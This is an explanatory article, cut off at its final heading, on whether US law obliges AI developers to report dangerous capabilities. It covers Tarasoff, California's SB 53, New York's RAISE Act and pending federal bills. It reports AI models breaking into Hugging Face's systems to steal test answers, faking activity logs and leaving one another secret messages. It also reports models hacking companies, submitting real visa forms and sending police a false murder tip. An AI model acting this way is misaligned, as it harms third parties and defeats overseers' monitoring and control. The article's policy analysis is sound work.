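# Legal duties to report dangerous AI capabilities

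## What a duty to report is, and who finds dangerous capabilities

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority a specified kind of fact, with a penalty for failing to do so. Such duties are common. Some US states, for instance, require a company to notify a regulator when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, so the duty arises after something has already gone wrong.

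People who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) models sometimes discover that a model can break into computer systems, or help someone make a biological weapon, before anybody has used it to do so. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, report that no broad US law requires developers to disclose an alarming new capability that has not yet caused concrete harm. Whether someone must report it under various narrower laws depends on exactly what was found and who found it. Legislators wrote many of these laws with other dangers in mind.

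### Capability, incident and vulnerability

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone used it or the model escaped human control, whether or not that has happened. An incident is an event that has happened, and a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone access a capability.

In late 2026, SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, found both a capability and a vulnerability in OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested in the weeks before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions on which experts average 21.6%, which is evidence of a capability. SecureBio also asked the model to help get dangerous orders past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies carry out. With the separate filtering software switched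 off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. This vulnerability was limited, because the variants with full production safeguards refused every request. OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request, but this repair did not reduce the model's knowledge of virology. The pre-release variants all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test.

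Merken and Scarcella describe an incident in which Claude models hacked into three companies' systems while their developer, Anthropic, was testing the models' cybersecurity skills. The ability to break in was a capability, and it led to an incident once a model entered an outsider's system. If something had stopped the model at the last moment and no harm had been done, the event would have been a near miss.

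Other papers define the categories differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, uses "vulnerability" for any set of conditions that may lead to an incident, which is broad enough to include some capabilities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a sequence in which a hazard inside a system meets the outside world and leads to either a near miss or actual harm. A dangerous capability in an unreleased model is at the start of that sequence, but much of the law applies only at the end. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions of an AI incident and found that most of those written for policy require harm to have already occurred. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues,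 2024) proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities separately from harms and near misses.

No one has precisely defined which capabilities count as "dangerous". Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*, such as a model that lets a non-expert design and synthesize a new biological or chemical weapon, but acknowledged that it was unclear where to draw the line. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) complained, unprompted, that existing definitions were too vague. A vague definition may lead a company that fears liability to report everything and overwhelm the recipient, or lead a company unsure whether the law protects its report to send nothing.

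### How capabilities come to light

Planned evaluations are the most orderly way to find dangerous capabilities. Developers publish the results in a "system card", a document describing a model and its tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several evaluations. In one, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and tested whether the model could predict which hypotheses they would support. In another, an outside firm, Sequitur Research, had the model carry out a simulated laboratory workflow that involved altering the DNA of three harmless organisms. Developers can also test how dangerous a model could become with further training. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes training gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download, to be as capable as possible in biology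 and hacking. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" threshold for biological risk.

Evaluations find only what somebody thought to test. Anderljung and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. Staff who use an unreleased model for their own coding or research may see it do something that no test covered, and a customer may discover the same thing after release. A tool built for a harmless purpose may also have dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who repurposed a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

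Outside testers may be hired evaluators or unaffiliated researchers. A hired evaluator works under an agreement and to the developer's timetable. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. An unaffiliated researcher needs no agreement if the model is free to download. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes two scientists putting a harmless question about preparing clinical samples to six models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The four downloadable models answered, and the expert of the pair gave the best answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test cost $4.59, which indicates how cheaply an outsider could come across a dangerous capability, although the question was harmless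 and so the test is not evidence of one.

The finder of a dangerous capability is whoever first learns of it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists developers, contracted evaluators, independent researchers and government testers as possible finders. Employees also belong on the list as individuals, because they may know something their employer would rather keep quiet.

### The default: no duty to warn

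Under the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, a person who knows that someone else poses a danger generally has no duty to warn anyone. Exceptions arise from relationships, professions and statutes. The best-known American case on the subject involves both a relationship and a profession.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents alleged that he had told his psychologist two months earlier that he intended to kill her. The psychologist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him when he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tatiana or her family. *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), decided by the Supreme Court of California, restated an exception to the general rule that applies when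 a defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim, in which case a duty can arise. Therapists have such a relationship with their patients, so a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The police had no such relationship with Poddar and owed Tatiana no duty. The court ruled before any trial, deciding that the parents could sue the therapists for failing to warn but not whether they would win.

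The American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies raised a serious objection on the therapists' side, telling the court that predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The Supreme Court of California answered that therapists need only show the skill normal in their profession, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. It also acknowledged that "legal duties are not discoverable facts of nature" but conclusions about when someone should pay for harm. Courts were still citing the California court on these points in 2025.

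The duty in Tarasoff probably would not extend very far to a person who knows what an AI model can do. Tarasoff involved a known patient and an identifiable victim, and a model that could help make a pathogen has neither until someone misuses it. A developer is more than a bystander, since the same opinion repeats the principle that people owe care to those whom their own conduct foreseeably endangers, and releasing a model is conduct. But courts enforce that duty of care through damages after an injury. It does not require a company to tell a government office about a model it has kept on its own servers.

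Statutes can override the default, but they tend to be narrow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company may find alarming behavior in testing without triggering any such rule.

### Seven questions

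Any reporting duty can be analyzed by asking the same seven questions. Tarasoff is a useful first example, partly because the court answered several of the questions so loosely.

| Question | Answer in Tarasoff |
|---|---|
| Whom does the duty bind? | A therapist, because of the relationship with the patient |
| What fact triggers it? | A serious danger that the patient will be violent to someone |
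| How certain must they be? | Certain enough that the therapist saw the danger, or by professional standards should have |
| Whom must they tell? | Nobody in particular: the victim, people likely to alert the victim, or the police, as the case requires |
| How soon? | No deadline beyond reasonable care |
| What does silence cost? | Damages, if the victim comes to harm |
| What protects the person who reports? | Only a general allowance for reasonable judgments that turn out wrong |

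Tarasoff did not create a reporting duty in this strict sense. It names no authority to report to, and telling the police did not get the therapists dismissed from the lawsuit.

Wei and Heim also use seven headings, but theirs describe a whole reporting system, including its purpose and what the recipient does with a report. The purpose affects the answers to the last two questions in the table. A system meant to punish needs penalties, but Wei and Heim argue that the prospect of a fine will deter people from coming forward, which a system meant to help an industry learn depends on. They found few systems that achieve both purposes.

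With AI, the degree of certainty may be the hardest to settle. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk. A 2025 trial gives some idea of that gap. Over eight weeks, Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks modelled on recovering a live virus from genetic material. Some could use language models and the rest had only the internet. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. A finder who read that result could reasonably have decided there was nothing to report.

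*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) weakens that reassurance. It re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, assembling pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them, about one in five, succeeded. But only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the lab work itself could have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models apparently caused some of the failure, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

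Legislators could require a report only when there is proof that a model really helps novices, but getting that proof takes something like an eight-week trial, and SecureBio had 22 days between first access and public release. They could instead require a report whenever a model gets a high test score, but the duty would then cover several leading models at once, since more than one now far outscores the experts. The court in Tarasoff could accept false alarms because warning one family takes little effort, but an agency that receives a report about every new model may stop reading the reports closely.

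AI also makes it harder to protect those who report dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that companies worry about trade secrets leaking once they share information outside the company. Finders may also face legal trouble. A person whose prompts draw nuclear secrets out of a model might have committed an offence, and checking that a model can do something illegal may itself be illegal. This legal risk gives even the most careful finders a reason to stay quiet. A safe harbour, which shields people who report in good faith from some or all legal consequences, would reduce the risk.

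### The test case

A hypothetical case shows how the seven questions apply. A company that trains some of the most capable general-purpose models has a new, unreleased model that turns out to be able to give a novice effective help with a listed pathogen, meaning one on the US government's list of biological agents and toxins that threaten public health or agriculture. With this help, a person without training could get through steps that would otherwise have stopped them. No one has been harmed or has broken a law, and because the model has stayed inside the company, there is no incident to report.

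Three parties know about the dangerous capability. An engineer at the company has seen the results but does not decide what happens to them. The company controls the model and can delay it, add safeguards or abandon it. An evaluation firm that the company hired has firsthand knowledge of the finding and depends on the company for access and future work.

Meanwhile, a researcher with no tie to any developer has found the same ability in a different model that anyone can download. She has no contract to break or employer to consult. But nobody can undo the problem, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people already have. Her report could still lead to other defences, such as tighter screening of DNA orders.

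## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring the companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain safety incidents to the state. These laws are the first place to look for a duty on the company in the test case, but they are narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the California office that receives such reports took the view that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

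### What the two companies disclosed

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though it did not know whose model was responsible.

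Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, and the models broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. OpenAI later found that they had also entered four accounts on other online services. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

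KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies about the breach. But OpenAI chose what to tell the public and when.

### California's four reportable incidents

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) listed only two publicly known frontier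 developers, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI as a large one.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
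3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that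 people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

The first three kinds of incident therefore require actual harm. The theft of a very dangerous model's weights would not by itself be a critical safety incident under SB 53. The Assembly's background paper describes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out the fourth kind, which can occur without anyone being hurt. A press release from the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, made the duty sound much wider, giving "major cyber-attacks" and loss of control as examples of what companies would report. The enacted text covers a major cyberattack only if it does catastrophic harm or meets all the conditions of the fourth kind.

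A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

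A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The act sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers, so they hardly have a full duty to report. Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, although Cal OES may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Apart from this confidentiality, the act gives developers no immunity for what they report about their own failures. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

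### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, narrowed the definition of a covered developer and delayed enforcement to January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly a developer must report an incident and how certain it must be that one occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York developers will have 72 hours to report an incident they reasonably believe has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when one has definitely taken place. Some summaries omit the reasonable-belief standard. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*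 (2025), for example, counts the 72 hours from when a company determines that an incident occurred. But the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's own account, also includes reasonable belief.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | The same |
| Certainty | The developer has discovered an incident | The developer reasonably believes one has occurred |
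| Recipient | Cal OES | The state, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The New York office will charge developers fees to pay for its work and be able to issue regulations. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that, as in California, private citizens cannot sue under the act. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* adds that the act exempts accredited universities doing academic research on AI models.

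Illinois's law, SB 315, also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that all three states define that term identically. So although New York's lower standard of certainty will require a developer to report an incident it reasonably believes has happened, that incident must still fit one of the same four descriptions.

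### Was the breach reportable?

Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face breach, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. Arnold and Llerena examined each element of the fourth kind, using information that was public in July 2026.

The first question is whether the models deceived OpenAI. They tried to pass its test with stolen answers after getting around its restrictions, which might count as deception. But deception is hard to define for an AI agent, especially if it depends on intent or concealment, and the models may simply have used every means available to finish the task. In July the public evidence did not settle whether they had tried to hide anything. Later evidence makes deception easier to establish. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left one another secret messages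 and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a fairly direct way to subvert monitoring, although OpenAI could still dispute whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI in particular.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. California's law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, so KQED went too far in reporting that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena could find no indication that anyone designed it to bring about an attack on a real company, so they thought this element was arguably met.

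The last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena concede that autonomous hacking ability raises the potential consequences of a model's actions, but add that most improvements in AI models do the same. The intrusion injured nobody, far short of 50 casualties, and cost relatively little. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the models arguably did both. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". But the act sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so each developer has to decide how much is material, and compared with what.

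These conditions must all be met at the same time. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the three laws covered the breach, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026 that the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's threshold and that AI companies' recent disclosures were voluntary (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He did not answer directly when asked whether any reports had come in through the state's new portal. John Lindsay, representing OpenAI at the same hearing, said he could not yet give a categorical legal classification of the incident because the company was still investigating.

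Snow's statement is the closest thing to an official finding, but it is limited. He did not go through the elements of the fourth category, and the legislator questioning him, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked about the thresholds for deaths and damage. He also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. Cal OES's view is also not final, since only the attorney general can seek a penalty. According to Mission Local, Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

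Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models involved in her company's own break-ins was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models, however serious the incidents are.

### The case for a narrow trigger

California legislators set the bar this high partly because the dangers looked distant when they began work on frontier models. The California State Assembly's background paper *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (May 2025) called the risks "for the moment, speculative and remote", though potentially catastrophic. An earlier and much broader bill by Wiener, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him calling the risks it addressed hypothetical, and SB 53 was the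 compromise that followed.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend AI companies to report all the ordinary security problems that any business has.

A reporting duty triggered by injury is also clearer, because a company can usually tell whether somebody has been injured, and a court can check. Terms such as "dangerous" or "concerning" are much harder to apply, and the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* had complained about that kind of vagueness. A developer that faces a $1 million penalty can fairly expect to know in advance what it must report.

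Arnold and Llerena reply that the trigger is backwards. Before sending a report, a developer must know that its model was deceptive and that the episode demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, but often nobody can know this without the information that incident reports are supposed to provide. When a disaster has already killed dozens of people, a report adds little to what the government will have learned from the news.

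The reply is strongest against the argument from clarity. Bodily injury is a clear test, but the only part of the definition that applies before anyone is harmed is also the hardest to interpret. The argument from cost is weak as well, at least for the reports SB 53 currently requires, which could fit on a page. Legislators' stated purpose also supports earlier reporting, because a trigger that mostly depends on injuries serves that purpose badly. According to SB 53's findings, incident reports should help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. The findings in the amended New York law, published by the New York State Senate, are similar.

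Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest covering information that is unexpected, that indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would be reportable even if it caused no harm. To limit the burden, they suggest a short initial notice with details to follow, periodic rather than immediate reports for less urgent events, and giving an agency narrow authority to adjust the list of reportable events.

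This proposal could also produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every unexpected attempt were reportable, developers would be filing constantly. Letting an agency adjust the list would help, because it could drop a type of event once it understood it well. But the agency would need staff who can tell which events are still informative, and developers would have to put up with changing rules.

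Events after the breach have strengthened the case for a wider trigger. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited what they could examine. Mission Local reports that their review covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how effectively it responded. They could therefore describe in some detail what the agents did, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. A regulator with a right to ask could have put that question to the company.

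Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Snow told the August hearing that Cal OES was evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if changes were needed.

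### Summaries of risk from internal use

A separate provision of SB 53 comes closer to a duty to report capabilities. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates to the office in writing. Failing to send a required summary carries the same penalty of up to $1 million. Cal OES must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

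This provision could cover a finding like one OpenAI announced in August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a threshold at which OpenAI thought the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that the company paused some internal work on it. A model that can do this is a danger inside the company's own network, even before release. Yet reaching the threshold was not a critical safety incident, because it involved no harm or deception.

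However, the duty applies to "any assessment" and does not itself require a company to carry one out or set a minimum standard for it. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses the risks of internal use, but the developer writes that framework itself. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report depends on an assessment with no minimum requirements, a company has an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all.

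Another weakness is that a quarterly summary could easily reach Cal OES after a model had gone on sale, since SecureBio had only 22 days of access before a launch. The office may also be unable to do much with the summary. Arnold and Llerena point out that some of the state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, even though the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security.

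### The test case under these laws

The company in the test case has no critical safety incident to report in any of the three states. New York's "reasonably believe" standard doesn't change this, because no incident has occurred.

If the company is a large frontier developer, it may have to mention the finding in its next quarterly summary to Cal OES, because SB 53 lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as catastrophic conduct. But the summary covers risks from internal use, and the company could argue that the danger comes from outsiders using the model after release. If it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the day of release, with any redactions needed to protect public safety or trade secrets. This requirement does not apply if the company abandons the model.

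Neither the engineer nor the evaluation firm has a duty to report anything under SB 53. The act protects some employees who choose to speak up, and it requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators.

The unaffiliated researcher can use California's reporting portal, which is open to the public, but the portal is for reports of critical safety incidents, and she has found only a capability. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers but can choose whether to review hers.

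## United States federal rules and proposals since 2023

In October 2023 a presidential order sought to require AI developers to give the federal government the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, even if nothing had gone wrong. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and nothing binding has replaced it. Several bills are pending in Congress. In October 2026 a White House task force told companies to report incidents immediately, but it did not name a law that requires them to.

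### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Under the order's definition, such a model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense, including a power to demand information. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

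Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. The order mentioned tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop or could find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any AI training run above 10^26 operations that they had under way or planned within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. Willfully withholding information demanded under the Defense Production Act is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but executives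 would have reason to take the prison term seriously.

The proposed rule came closer to a duty to report capabilities than anything in the state laws. But it required reports on a fixed schedule, so a company that discovered a capability just after filing could have waited months to report it. Opponents also argued that Congress never meant the Defense Production Act to support an ongoing survey of software companies. No court had settled that question when President Donald Trump revoked the underlying executive order on January 20, 2025, and the rule never became final.

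### A bill that names capabilities

On June 25, 2026, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would make reporting a statutory duty. His office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had no clear, formal way to learn when something goes wrong with the most advanced models.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers to cover. A covered developer would then have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that "reportable activity" had occurred. The bill lists seven kinds:

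1. Behavior indicating that a model is trying to escape human control, for instance by deceiving evaluators, resisting shutdown or getting into systems without authorization.
2. Theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out.
3. Capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure.
4. An unprompted ability to speed up or automate AI research, if the developer has reason to think this could seriously affect national security or public safety.
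5. Capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons when they could not otherwise do so.
6. A near miss that would have posed a serious risk and that only luck, or somebody other than the developer, prevented.
7. Anything else that Commerce adds by regulation.

The third, fourth and fifth kinds do not require an incident. The first would also have applied to the Hugging Face breach if Commerce had covered the models involved. Behavior that appears only in a test designed to elicit it is exempt, unless it suggests that the model would do something similar in real use.

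The wording on capabilities is loose. Help with weapons counts if it "could" be material and "could" pose serious risks, and a developer need only reasonably believe that the model can give it. A company looking at GPT-6.2 Astra's virology score might well believe this, while one that gave more weight to Active Site's trial of novices might not. The deadline is also unclear, because the seven days start when the developer learns that an activity "has occurred", and a capability does not occur on a particular day. The natural reading is that they start when the developer learns of the capability. Commerce would have to issue guidelines and reduce unnecessary ambiguity, and the clarity of the duty would depend heavily on how well it did that.

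If a report revealed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs. It could also subpoena records and witnesses, which matters because companies do not always answer voluntary questions. For example, a follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar repeats a question that the company's first reply did not address, about whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its cybersecurity tests before July 23. A developer that broke the act would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would be a separate offense.

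The bill has made little progress. It was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Moran introduced it (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and another bill tracker still listed it as "Introduced" in late August (PolicyRisk, *AI Incident Reporting Act*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an overview published on December 4, and did not include Moran's.

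### The rival bills

One of those three is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the same committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, uses the states' term "critical safety incident" but drops their injury requirement for two of the four kinds of incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model would be reportable even if no one were injured.

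| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Listed capabilities, behaviors, thefts and near misses | A critical safety incident |
| Certainty | The developer knows or reasonably believes | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | The Secretary of Commerce | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 72 hours, and 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent |
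| Penalty for silence | Up to $2 million per day | Up to $1 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act would therefore be faster but would not cover a capability that had not led to an incident. Two other provisions would partly make up for this. Large developers would send Commerce regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, as in California, but Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks behind them. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organization. At least every six months, that organization would send its assessment to the developer and the government at the same time, including any weakness it had found in the developer's handling of catastrophic risk. None of the state laws places such a reporting duty on an outside evaluator.

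*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the original bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially but would not protect an employee who did so from being fired. It also says the sponsor's summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would override. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revision would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it.

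The overview also covers two other bills. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. A draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Government testing would make reporting duties less important, because officials would no longer have to wait for companies to report what they had found. However, most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to take effect.

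Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a narrower proposal that overlaps with the fourth item on Moran's list. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Visa forms and a murder tip

While Congress considered these bills, Anthropic discovered that its models had been filling in real government forms. One model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a State Department visa form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form online and submitted that. It filed one application in May 2026 and 19 in August, all incomplete. The State Department processed none of them and said that nobody had broken into its systems.

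In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

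Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on October 9, 2026. The company said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force named after the administration's preferred term for AI, responded the same day. It told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, and said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

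### What force the instruction has

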